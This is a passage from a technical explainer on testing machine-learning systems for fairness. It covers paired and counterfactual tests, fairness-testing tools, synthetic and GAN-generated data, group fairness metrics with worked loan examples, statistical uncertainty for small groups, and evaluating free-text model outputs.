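Paired tests also miss discrimination through a *proxy*, an ordinary input that correlates with a sensitive attribute. Income and savings, for example, can correlate with age. Suppose the bank removes race from its data but keeps the postcode, and the program approves 30% of applicants from one district and 50% from everywhere else. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in that district, the program approves 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34% of Black applicants and 46% of white applicants. Yet changing only race in a paired test would not change any decisions.

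One participant interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues reported that the model was fairer after they removed gender and city from the data. Removing city was sensible if it acted as a proxy for a protected attribute, but the quotation doesn't include how the team measured the improvement. A paired test that changed only gender could not have shown it, because the model no longer received gender as an input.

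The tester could change the postcode along with race. That would expose the proxy in the example, but it would also flag a problem even if the bank had a good reason to treat the districts differently, such as the value of the houses that secure the loans. Someone has to decide which inputs should change together, and that decision depends on what the bank means by fairness.

### The chatbot team that kept its best queries

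Boufaied and colleagues also interviewed someone whose team tested a chatbot for religious bias. The team sent the chatbot versions of the same query from Christians and Muslims, and called it fair if the results were equal.

This paired test works well for many questions. For example, a request for help with a job application should get an equally helpful answer whatever the user's religion. But equal results are the wrong standard for some queries. If a Christian and a Muslim each ask where to attend a weekly service, they should get different answers.

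One participant's team found that a chatbot behaved differently when the wording of a query changed, so they rephrased each query many times while preserving its meaning. Testing many wordings was also useful because real users phrase things in many ways, and the chatbot might pass on a single wording by luck. The participant said that they then "pick the queries" on which the chatbot "behaved less sensitively towards sensitive attributes".

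This last step, keeping only the best version of each query, hides the fault that the earlier steps could find. Suppose the team writes 10 versions of each of 100 queries, and the chatbot treats the two religions differently on 30% of the versions. About 300 of the 1,000 versions would fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 10 versions of a query fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so the team would almost certainly report no failures. Even if the chatbot failed on 80% of the versions, only about 11 of the 100 queries would show a problem.

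A more charitable reading is that the team may have been choosing wording for the product itself, such as standing instructions that the software adds to each conversation, since Boufaied and colleagues discuss this quotation alongside updates to prompts. The team would then be repairing the product and would need to test the repair on queries that played no part in choosing the wording. Real users would still type whatever they liked. If the team was running a test, it should keep every version and report how many failed, listing the worst first. The participant said the team logs its queries, so it may still have the results it needs.

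### Programs that write the tests

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, and researchers have automated it since at least 2017, when Galhotra and colleagues released a program called Themis. The tester gives Themis a list of inputs and their valid values. Themis generates random applicants, varies their sensitive attributes, and calculates the share of applicants for whom the output changes.

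Themis saves time by skipping tests whose results follow from earlier ones. If changing age alone alters the decision for 10% of applicants, then allowing both age and race to change must alter it for at least 10%. A tester who only wants to know which combinations reach 10% doesn't need to test age and race together. Galhotra and colleagues report that this makes the set of tests 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

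Random tests are good for estimating how common a fault is but slow at finding rare faults. If the applicant's race changes the decision for one applicant in 1,000, 400 random pairs have only a 33% chance of including even one case. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes how Aequitas, a tool from 2018, deals with this in two stages. The tool first samples at random until it finds inputs that reveal discrimination, then searches among similar inputs for more. This works well when faults cluster, for example among applicants who only just qualify.

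Aequitas deliberately searches where faults are likely, so if it finds 500 discriminatory inputs among 1,000 it tried, this doesn't mean that the program discriminates against half of all applicants. Aequitas can also retrain the model on the inputs it finds. Because those inputs are then training data, the team needs new ones to check whether the retraining worked.

Later methods use more information about the model. According to *Fairway* (2020), researchers at IBM combined local explanations of a model's decisions with symbolic execution, a technique that works out which inputs lead a program down each path. *From Literature to Practice* (Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) lists 41 fairness testing tools, many of them difficult to install. Some, such as ADF and EIDIG, need access to a neural network's internals to calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to flip the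 output. Others generate text. ASTRAEA builds sentences from a grammar, BiasFinder tests programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and BiasAsker tests chatbots.

To test language models, researchers have mostly adapted *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should when the correct output is unknown. A paired test is a simple example. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several fairness tools that use this method, including Meta-Fair and GenFair. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses small input changes to test small language models that look up documents before answering. In such a system, changing a name could affect both which documents the software finds and what the model writes about them.

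*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces CAFFE, which comes closest to what the chatbot team lacked. CAFFE generates pairs of prompts based on real-world stereotypes and varies the wording while trying to preserve the meaning. Each test case also records the prompt's intent, the conversational context, the fairness threshold and the test environment. Recording the intent could help with the question about weekly services, because the tester can mark it as one where the answers should differ.

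### Simulating conditions that the data lack

Sometimes a dataset lacks examples of a situation rather than of a kind of person. One participant in the South American study changed lighting and noise to enlarge a training set, and another used simulated data where there were too few real samples.

Simulating a change in lighting can reveal unfairness even if the change affects everybody's photograph in the same way. Suppose a camera records brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the gap between two fingers is 10% darker than the fingers. The difference is 20 levels on a light-skinned hand with a brightness of 200, but only 6 on a dark-skinned hand with a brightness of 60. If the light falls to a tenth of its original level, the differences shrink to 2 levels and 0.6, so the camera may no longer record the gap on the darker hand. A team would discover this only by dimming the photographs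 of every group and reporting each group's results separately.

Simulation also lets researchers change one condition at a time. In ordinary photo collections, one group may be photographed more often at an angle or in poor light, so it is hard to tell whether a face-recognition model fails because of the face or the photograph. *GANDiff FR* (2025) addresses this with synthetic faces whose pose, lighting and expression the researcher controls.

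A simulation can only reveal problems caused by the features it includes. For example, dimming a photograph on a computer doesn't reproduce the blur from a longer exposure. The problem is worse for loan data, because a bank can invent 1,000 applicants who have just lost their jobs but doesn't know which of them would repay. If it assumes that 40% would, any error rates it calculates for them will depend on that assumption. The bank can still use the simulated applicants in a paired test, which doesn't require knowing who would repay.

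### Generative adversarial networks

Two participants at the South American company said their teams used *generative adversarial networks* (GANs) to create examples that the original dataset lacked. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The *generator* turns random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates which are real.

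Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's settings so that it makes fewer mistakes and adjusting the generator's settings so that the discriminator makes more. After many rounds, the generated images should look realistic. With unlimited data, computing time and network capacity, the generator would eventually reproduce the full variety of the training images.

In practice, a GAN often fails to reproduce rare kinds of image, because the generator gets its feedback from the discriminator, which has little opportunity to learn about them. If 20 of 10,000 photographs show elderly hands and each training step uses 64 photographs, only about one step in eight will include an elderly hand. The generator can do well by producing only convincing young hands. Researchers call this *mode collapse*. The GAN can also fail in the opposite way, by memorising the 20 photographs and producing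 near copies of them.

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) measured how well GANs preserve the share of minority faces in their training data. They trained GANs on about 17,000 photographs of engineering professors at American universities and had people classify the generated faces. In the original photographs, 20% of the faces had mostly feminine features and 24% had non-white skin. In 150 images from DCGAN, then the GAN that practitioners used most, the shares were 6.7% and 1.3%. ProGAN, a more advanced version, did not significantly reduce the share of feminine faces, but it more than halved the share of non-white faces, to 11.3%. People also agreed less often on how to classify the feminine and non-white faces from DCGAN, which suggests that these faces were of lower quality.

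A team that added such images to its data would make the imbalance worse and might not notice. *A Systematic Study on Quantifying Bias in GAN-Augmented Data* (Liu, 2023) examined metrics that might detect the problem automatically and found none that worked reliably across different kinds of image, so the team would have to look at the images and count.

One of the South American participants said the team's GANs created people "with characteristics that were not on the original dataset". A GAN trained only on that dataset may combine features in new ways, but it has no information about what a missing group looks like. The claim is more plausible if the team's GANs were also trained on other photographs.

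### What newer generators changed

Most newer image generators are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, usually following a written description. A team can ask for a particular group by name and get as many pictures as it wants, and the model may have learned about that group from millions of pictures outside the team's own data. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes a medical example in which a diffusion model learned from outside collections, including unlabelled images from the place where the classifier would be used. The researchers then specified both a diagnosis and a type of patient to fill gaps in the classifier's training data.

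Synthetic data can fill gaps in a dataset, but it brings in gaps from the data used to train the generator. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a large set of artificial faces with controlled demographic balance. Models trained on it had smaller differences between groups and still performed usefully. But the faces come from two existing models, both of which carry biases from their own training data. Faces with combinations of characteristics that were rare in those data may be less varied or less realistic, even in a set with 1,000 faces from every group.

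Language models have also made text easy to produce. A team can ask one to write 500 loan enquiries in the style of elderly immigrants, but the results may not match how elderly immigrants actually write.

### Whether synthetic training data narrows the gaps

The experiments disagree, and the differences in design go some way towards explaining why.

The largest improvement comes from medicine. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect covid-19 in chest scans and compared results across ten groups defined by sex and age. They scored the predictions for each group with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. A classifier trained on 58,499 real images averaged 0.78 but scored only 0.17 for the worst group.

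The researchers then generated 40,000 synthetic images, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. A classifier trained first on these and then briefly on 585 real images averaged about 0.8 and scored 0.52 for the worst group. When they instead mixed the same synthetic images with 500 real ones in a single round of training, the average was 0.70 and the worst group scored 0.16, slightly below the original. Training first on synthetic images that copied the imbalance of the real data gave a lower average than using real data alone, at every amount of real data they tried.

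The headline comparison is probably too favourable. The generator had trained on 62,829 other real images, so the method needed many more than 585. The researchers also appear to have tested the classifiers on those 62,829 images. If so, the synthetic training images contained information about the test patients, which is a less direct form of training and testing on the same images. The generator's training doesn't explain the effects of order and balance, because the same generator produced the images in all of those comparisons.

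*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports a similar result for chest X-rays. When models trained on synthetic images before real ones, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank by an average of 16% on data from outside the training distribution.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found the opposite with text. They trained a small language model on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, then had it write new biographies, each starting with the first few words of a real one. They trained the model on its own output, generated another set, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round they tested how often it correctly identified the profession in real biographies of men and women.

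The typical gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8 percentage points after one round, and eventually to 19.4. At the start, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses; by the end, the difference was 43 points. In a control experiment, the typical gap for a model trained repeatedly on the human biographies stayed between about 11 and 13 points.

But the increase wasn't steady. When the researchers generated biographies from a few complete examples instead, the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth, when the model had become noticeably worse at the task overall. The model is also tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters. The synthetic text replaced the human text with no attempt to balance it and carried over its stereotypes, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues designed their images to fill gaps. A company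 that lets a model generate extra data without specifying who should be in it is doing something closer to the biography experiment.

The most relevant evidence for tabular data, such as loan and census records, comes from *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026). They generated 500,000 artificial records from nearly 490,000 American census survey records, which included about ten times as many white people as Black people. They compared how often each pair of characteristics occurred together in the real and artificial data. Every method they tried was less accurate for Black people. With one of the better methods, about 3% of the distribution was misplaced for white people, compared with 11 to 12% for Black people.

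The effect on predictions was smaller. When the researchers trained a program to predict income on the artificial records from that method, its score fell by about 1 point out of 100 for all groups, and slightly more for Black people than for white people. Building a separate generator for each group made the artificial records much more accurate for Black people in most cases. But with some methods the income predictions for Black men got considerably worse, so more accurate records do not always lead to better predictions.

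Reviews of face recognition also conflict. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that synthetic training data has "compelling advantages in mitigating demographic bias". *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) found that most synthetic datasets gave lower accuracy than real ones for every ethnic group in a standard test. Models trained on synthetic faces typically did worst on African faces, while those trained on real faces did worst on Asian ones. Both reviews could be right, because a gap can shrink while accuracy falls for everyone. If accuracy drops from 95% to 85% for one group and from 88% to 82% for another, the gap narrows from 7 points to 3.

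*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) derives conditions under which fully balancing the groups improves fairness. It also finds that the generator's errors matter more in groups that receive more synthetic data. Suppose a bank has 100 real records from a minority and 10% of its synthetic records are wrong. If it adds 100 synthetic records, 5% of the total will be wrong, but if it adds 900 to match the majority, 9% will be wrong. The smallest group needs the most synthetic data, and the generator usually reproduces that group least accurately.

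### Synthetic people as test cases

Synthetic data can also help when a test set contains too few people from a group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated a classifier's score for each group in two ways, using either a small real test set or a large synthetic one, and checked both estimates against a large real test set. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real images, the synthetic estimate was off by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.18 for the estimate from real data. For larger groups, the estimate from real data was more accurate, with an average error of 0.07 compared with 0.18 for the synthetic one.

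*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) similarly found that synthetic patients gave more precise estimates for rare combinations of characteristics, but that for the nine most common combinations the average error was 0.038 with synthetic patients and 0.010 with real ones.

This suggests using real data wherever there is enough and synthetic data to decide which small groups to investigate first. But in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the generator had trained on about 72% of the images from which the researchers drew both real test sets, so a company whose generator was not trained on images of its test patients should expect larger errors. The labels on synthetic people also need checking. A separate classifier assigned the study's synthetic scans to the requested age group only 33 to 37% of the time, compared with 20%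 for guessing. Either the classifier was poor at judging age, or many of the scans did not match their age labels.

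## Accuracy, precision, recall and comparisons between groups

Whether the test data are real or synthetic, testers need to turn the program's decisions into figures they can judge as a pass or a fail. One participant at the South American company told de Souza Santos and colleagues that the team uses accuracy and precision to check a model's performance. Another listed accuracy, recall and precision as ways "to ensure that there are no apparent biases". These measures are sensible, but a team that calculates them only for everybody together can get good figures from a program that works badly for a minority.

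### Three measures from one table

Suppose the bank tests its loan program on 1,000 applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. It knows which applicants would repay, and half of each group would. A *confusion matrix* is a table that counts the correct and incorrect decisions of each kind.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (approved, would repay) | 405 | 25 | 430 |
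| False negatives (rejected, would repay) | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| False positives (approved, would default) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True negatives (rejected, would default) | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct, or (430 + 450) / 1,000 = 88%. *Precision* is the share of approved applicants who would repay, or 430 / 480 = 90%. *Recall* is the share of qualified applicants whom the program approves, or 430 / 500 = 86%. Low precision costs the bank money, while low recall hurts qualified applicants who are refused loans.

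Recall is 405 / 450 = 90% in group A but 25 / 50 = 50% in group B, so the system misses half of the qualified applicants in group B. Overall recall is still 86% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%) because nine-tenths of the qualified applicants belong to group A. A manager who saw only the overall figures would probably be satisfied.

Accuracy can even improve while group B's treatment gets worse. Suppose an update raises recall to 92% in group A and lowers it to 40% in group B, and changes nothing else. The program now approves nine more qualified people from group A and five fewer from group B, so accuracy rises from 88% to 88.4%.

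A system can be 90% accurate overall while being right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, an extreme case given in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021). *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (Alsayed, 2026) describes a less extreme case, in which a system with 75% accuracy missed 11% of positive cases in one age group and 50% in another, though these extremes may be partly noise if those groups were small.

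One participant in the South American study warned that if a database is unbalanced, "accuracy can mask the actual performance of the algorithm". The quotation doesn't make clear what kind of imbalance the participant meant, and the right response depends on the kind.

If "unbalanced" means that one outcome is rare, a measure other than accuracy can help. When 95 of every 100 applicants would repay, a program that approves everybody is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Its precision and recall for repayers are also high, at 95% and 100%. To see the problem, the team would have to calculate recall for defaulters, which is zero.

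If "unbalanced" means that one group is small, as in the bank's test, the team has to split the results by group. Switching from accuracy to precision or recall doesn't solve the problem.

### The same table, group by group

*Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting a measure separately for each group. *Group fairness metrics* then compare the results. In the conditions below, the vertical bar means "given that the applicant".

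- *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates: P(approved | is in A) = P(approved | is in B). The program approves 450 of 900 people in group A (50%) and 30 of 100 in group B (30%). The gap is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a rule of thumb in employment.
- *Equal opportunity* requires equal recall: P(approved | would repay, is in A) = P(approved | would repay, is in B). The figures are 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points.
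- *Equalized odds* requires equal recall and also equal false-positive rates: P(approved | would default, is in A) = P(approved | would default, is in B). The false-positive rate is 45 / 450 = 10% in group A and 5 / 50 = 10% in group B, so that gap is zero. The program still fails because of the gap in recall.
- *Predictive parity* requires equal precision: P(would repay | approved, is in A) = P(would repay | approved, is in B). Precision is 90% in group A and 25 / 30 = 83% in group B, a gap of 7 points.

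The same 1,000 decisions therefore produce gaps ranging from 0 to 40 points, depending on the measure. A bank that worried mainly about bad loans might check only precision and false positives, and would miss most of the problem, which is that the program rejects qualified people from group B.

A real bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. It can calculate approval rates and precision for each group, but it can't calculate recall, where the gap is largest, without making assumptions about those applicants.

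### How much fifty people can show

The recall estimate for group B is based on only 50 qualified applicants. Its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, so the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 50%, is roughly 36% to 64%. For group A, with 450 qualified applicants, the interval is about 87% to 93%. The interval for the gap between the groups is about 26 to 54 points, so the bank can be confident that there is a gap but unsure how large it is.

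The false-positive gap of zero is much weaker evidence. It comes from 5 mistakes among 50 people, and the interval for group B's rate runs from about 4% to 21%. The true rate could easily be half or nearly twice group A's.

That last interval uses the *Wilson method*, which works better than the simple formula when groups are small or rates are close to 0% or 100%. If a program wrongly approved none of 10 people, the simple formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 10 people are too few to rule out a higher rate. The Wilson interval is 0% to 28%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free statistical toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance between groups of patients, uses the Wilson method.

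Small sample sizes seriously limit comparisons between groups in medicine. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested models that read ultrasound scans of the heart. For one model, the confidence interval for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis) was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for the other groups. An interval 100 points wide includes every possible value, so it is uninformative. The model seemed to do better on white patients, but the intervals were too wide to confirm this.

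Smaller groups can also be the most important ones to test. Barocas and colleagues cite *Gender Shades*, an influential study of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall, so testing gender and skin tone separately would have understated the problem. But if the bank splits group B's 50 qualified applicants into 25 women and 25 men, the interval for each group widens to about 20 percentage points on either side.

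To limit false alarms from testing many groups, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and applies a *Bonferroni correction*, which in effect divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of comparisons. The bank's 40-point gap would still be statistically significant after a correction for thousands of comparisons. But with only 50 qualified people in group B, the bank would usually miss a 7-point gap, which is more than the 5 points it allows, even without a correction.

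Sutariya and Petersen instead compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This can make a difference easier to see, but it leaves out young men and older women, so it can't show whether age, gender or the combination is responsible.

### Criteria that conflict when groups differ

In the bank's test, half of each group would repay. This share is the *base rate*. When it differs between groups, some of the fairness criteria become incompatible.

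Suppose 50 of every 100 applicants in group A would repay, but 20 of every 100 in group B. In group A, the program approves 40 of the 50 who would repay and 10 of the 50 who wouldn't. The table shows what happens in group B if the bank requires different kinds of equality with group A.

| | Approval rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
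| Group B, equal recall and false-positive rate | 32% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, equal recall and precision | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Group B, equal approval rate (best case) | 50% | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |

In the second row, the program approves 16 of the 20 people in group B who would repay and 16 of the 80 who wouldn't. This satisfies equalized odds, but half of the loans to group B aren't repaid, compared with a fifth in group A. In the last row, the program has to fill 50 places in group B, so it approves all 20 people who would repay and 30 who wouldn't.

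The conflict follows from a short formula:

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [recall / false-positive rate]

In group A, the odds that an approved applicant will repay are 1 × 4 = 4, a precision of 80%. In group B they are 0.25 × 4 = 1, a precision of 50%. If both groups have the same recall and false-positive rate but different base rates, their precision must differ, unless the program never approves anyone who would default, in which case precision is 100% in every group. Even a perfect program would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it would fail demographic parity. When base rates differ, a program can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it approves unqualified people as readily as qualified ones, which makes it useless.

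The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate who will reoffend. Boufaied and colleagues cite an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS systematically overestimated the risk for Black defendants compared with white ones. They note that if the program must be equally precise for both groups, its error rates cannot also be equal.

The vocabulary is confusing even for specialists. Boufaied and colleagues define demographic parity and statistical parity as the same thing in their introduction, but a few pages later describe them as two criteria that are very unlikely to be met at the same time.

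A difference in precision between groups may reflect only different base rates, as in the second row of the table, where the program is equally good at recognising qualified people in both groups. The same is true of the *F1 score*, a popular measure that combines precision and recall. Sutariya and Petersen therefore consider measures that depend on the base rate unsuitable for comparing groups. This is good advice for a team that wants to know whether its model works equally well for each group, but too strict for a bank that wants to know how many of its loans to each group go bad.

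People disagree about which criterion matters most, and they can't settle it by calculation. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 stakeholders matched fairness metrics to features such as gender or age, making 128 choices in all. They most often chose *counterfactual fairness* (31 choices), which requires that the decision would be the same if the person's sensitive attribute were different. A fairness rule of the participant's own was second (28), and equal opportunity was third (20). Most participants used more than one metric. According to the study, AI experts more often choose metrics that are easier to calculate, such as demographic parity.

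### What practitioners measure

Most practitioners don't yet choose between these criteria. Boufaied and colleagues asked the 26 participants in their study which metrics their teams used to check fairness. Three named explicit fairness metrics, 11 used standard performance metrics such as accuracy or the F1 score instead, and 12 reported little or no fairness evaluation.

The same paper also gives the figures as 2, 16 and 8. The boundary between the last two categories is unclear, which may explain the difference. One participant said "No metrics... only accuracy", which could count as a substitute or as no evaluation. In both counts, only two or three of the 26 used metrics designed for fairness. The sample comes mostly from teams of 4 to 12 people, and large companies with dedicated fairness staff may well do better.

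A senior data science manager in North America was one of the few who did. The manager's team used an existing software library to calculate demographic parity, equalized odds, the ratio of approval rates and several other measures. By contrast, another participant called a model fair if its accuracy was above 80%, a test that the bank's program would pass. This participant, a practising professional, answered before the interviewers had explained what they meant by fairness. Most of the other participants also began by confusing fairness with accuracy or robustness, and the answers improved after the explanation.

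De Souza Santos and colleagues call this strategy "use of well-defined metrics", but the metrics their participants described don't always seem well defined. One participant said the team "didn't always have clear metrics to measure performance", which made bias hard to identify. Another complained of "unlawful metrics" (probably a poor translation of something like "invalid") that gave a false impression that the model was performing well. In the published quotations about accuracy, precision or recall, no participant mentions calculating them separately for different groups.

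Academics are more likely to use fairness metrics, but not necessarily for better reasons. Putman and colleagues examined 312 papers that assessed the fairness of predictions on real data. The papers used 144 mathematically distinct metrics, and about 80% of all uses involved metrics that come from the confusion matrix. In three-quarters of the papers, the researchers justified their choice only by citing earlier work that had used the same metric, and in fewer than 5% they gave evidence that it suited the situation. This literature therefore gives practitioners little guidance on which metric to use. None of the researchers consulted the people the algorithm made predictions about.

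### When equal performance is the wrong target

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that it can be a mistake to treat a performance gap between groups as a sign of unfairness, as teams that split their results by group usually do. Even when data is plentiful and representative, and accurate predictions are good for every group, the best possible model generally performs differently for different groups because the groups themselves differ.

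Suppose that in both groups, 90% of applicants with steady incomes would repay, and 20% of those with irregular incomes would. The bank has no other useful information, so its program approves only applicants with steady incomes. In group A, 80 of every 100 applicants have steady incomes. Of these, 72 would repay, as would 4 of the other 20, so recall is 72 / 76 = 95%. In group B, 40 of every 100 applicants have steady incomes. Of these, 36 would repay, as would 12 of the other 60, so recall is 36 / 48 = 75%.

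The gap is 20 points, although the program's estimates are exactly right and it treats people with the same kind of income identically. To close the gap, the bank would have to lend to people in group B who have a 20% chance of repaying, or turn away people in group A who have a 90% chance.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a *controlled evaluation* to supplement the usual comparison. The team weights everyone's results so that the mix of incomes matches group B's, 40% steady and 60% irregular. Recall in this reweighted population is 75%, the same as in group B, so the difference in incomes explains the whole gap. If the program had also rejected people with steady incomes because they lived in group B's neighbourhoods, part of the gap would have remained.

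What to control for depends on how the groups differ. For loans, matching on inputs such as income works if people with the same inputs are equally likely to repay in both groups. By contrast, if an illness is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in both, a model that reads only the symptoms will have equal recall and false-positive rates without any adjustment. A gap in recall would then suggest either that the illness looks different in the two groups or that the model is using group membership.

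The researchers tried the method on American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups, and found that the explanation for differences in performance depended on the task. Differences in the inputs accounted for much of the performance gap when the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, giving the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly all groups.

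Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that controlled evaluation has its own weaknesses. It can't distinguish a good model from a bad one that ignores group membership. For example, a program that approved people at random would pass the income test, because its recall would be the same in both groups at every level of income. The method can also fail when the data leave people out in a way that depends on the outcome, as a bank's data do if it has repayment records only for the people it approved.

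Controlled evaluation also doesn't address whether a gap in recall is fair. If people in group B have irregular incomes because employers discriminate against them, the mix of incomes explains the gap without making it fair. A bank could easily abuse the method by controlling for whatever makes the gap disappear. Pfohl and colleagues leave open when adjusting for such differences is justified.

Sutariya and Petersen found a similar ambiguity in medical images. The accuracy of a model that detects skin cancer differed significantly between groups of patients, but the main reason seemed to be that cancer was more common in some groups. They found no significant difference in *AUROC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

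Their second model, which read chest X-rays, was less reliable for some racial groups at deciding whether an X-ray showed no disease, but again AUROC didn't differ significantly between groups. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, yet a single cutoff score led to different error rates. This suggests trying a different cutoff before rebuilding the model. Patients receive the decision, not the ranking, so the different error rates still affect them. The test set had only 1,757 images across five racial groups, so it may have been too small to show that the model ranked some groups worse than others.

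### Choices that affect the result

Before calculating anything, a team has to decide what to test and on whom. In 2021, Barocas and colleagues at Microsoft used face recognition to show how these decisions can create or conceal a gap between groups.

An AI system often has several parts. A face-recognition system, for example, has to find a face in the picture before it can identify the person. If a team tests identification only on pictures where the system found a face, it leaves out everyone whose face the system missed. The South American company's sign-language project could have a similar problem if its software locates the hands before reading the sign.

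Conditions such as lighting can also distort the comparison. In tests by the American standards agency NIST, commercial face-recognition systems failed to match two pictures of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. But NIST noted that the time between the two pictures differed between groups, which may have caused the difference. One solution is to keep such conditions constant, for example by using only well-lit pictures. But this can hide a real problem, because poor light affects face detection more for people with darker skin. Barocas and colleagues prefer to test under a range of conditions, with the same mix for each group if possible.

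Test data with enough people in each group are hard to find. *Gender Shades* examined two existing collections of photographs and found that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other. To get enough people in each group, it built its own collection from the websites of six national parliaments, three in Africa and three in Europe, chosen for their balance of women and men. The official portraits had fairly uniform lighting and poses, so the collection couldn't be used to test how the programs would perform on a badly lit snapshot.

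Somebody also has to decide who belongs to which group. People can describe themselves, but many datasets don't include self-descriptions or a way to contact the people in them. Guessing from appearance leads to errors, and some people object to strangers assigning them a race or gender.

The way a team presents a gap can make it look larger or smaller. In the bank's original test, recall is 90% in group A and 50% in group B. The team could report that group B's recall is a little over half of group A's, or that the program wrongly rejects qualified people five times as often in group B (50% versus 10%). Barocas and colleagues favour reporting error rates, partly because readers tend to overlook differences between percentages in the high nineties. Going from 98% to 99% correct halves the number of people harmed, even though the change sounds trivial. The team should choose how to present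 the gap before seeing the results.

All these calculations also depend on the recorded outcomes being right. Suppose the bank records a default after one missed payment for people in group B, but its staff quietly give people in group A a second chance. The program could then appear equally accurate for both groups by reproducing the staff's favouritism. Barocas and colleagues warn that even a careful test gives meaningless results if nobody can tell how the records are wrong.

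### When the output is free text

A confusion matrix needs a decision and a correct answer, but a chatbot's reply often has neither. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) points out that the usual group fairness metrics apply to numerical outputs and don't suit long answers.

Teams can still use the ordinary measures if the model's text leads to a label or a score. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examines language models that grade call-centre staff. It uses the change rate and the average size of the change in score. If a transcript scores 80 with one name and 74 with another, the change is 6 points. Neither measure shows which group the changes favour.

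For longer answers, a team can compare meanings. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes CAFFE, a tool that generates paired prompts and counts a fairness bug when the two answers differ by more than a set threshold on a similarity score. A similarity score may miss a small but important change, such as "senior" becoming "junior" in career advice.

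*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* compares groups of answers instead of single pairs to allow for random variation. A team could check, for example, whether answers to women differ from answers to men more than answers to different women differ from one another. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared how two language models respond to users with different identities. It generated only one answer per prompt and identity from each model, so a difference within one pair could be chance, though averages over many prompts may still be informative.

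Even asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't account for its sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions, then changed the patient's gender in each. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they instead kept the gender the same and rephrased one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference, about seven questions, was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not strong evidence of gender bias on its own.

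The researchers recommend comparing every such test with a set of harmless rewordings that change about as much of the text. When they applied this method to an earlier study of how patients' gender and style of writing affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as would be expected by chance with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each. The method still found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

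Counting changed answers is a crude way to make this comparison. If the model's confidence in "yes" falls from 95% to 85% when testers change the patient to a woman, the answer is still "yes", so the count stays the same. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure how much the model's probabilities change and in which direction. This requires access to the probabilities, which a company that buys its language model from another firm may not have.

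## A/B tests for differences between groups of users

The tests described so far use stored, altered or artificial data. An *A/B test* compares two versions of a system on its real users, so it can measure how they react as well as what the system outputs. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed depend on live tests for this reason.

### From an ordinary A/B test to a fairness test

Suppose the bank has a program that chooses which loan to offer each visitor to its website, and engineers have written a new version. An ordinary A/B test has four steps:

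1. The bank chooses an outcome, such as the share of visitors who take out a loan, and decides how many visitors it needs.
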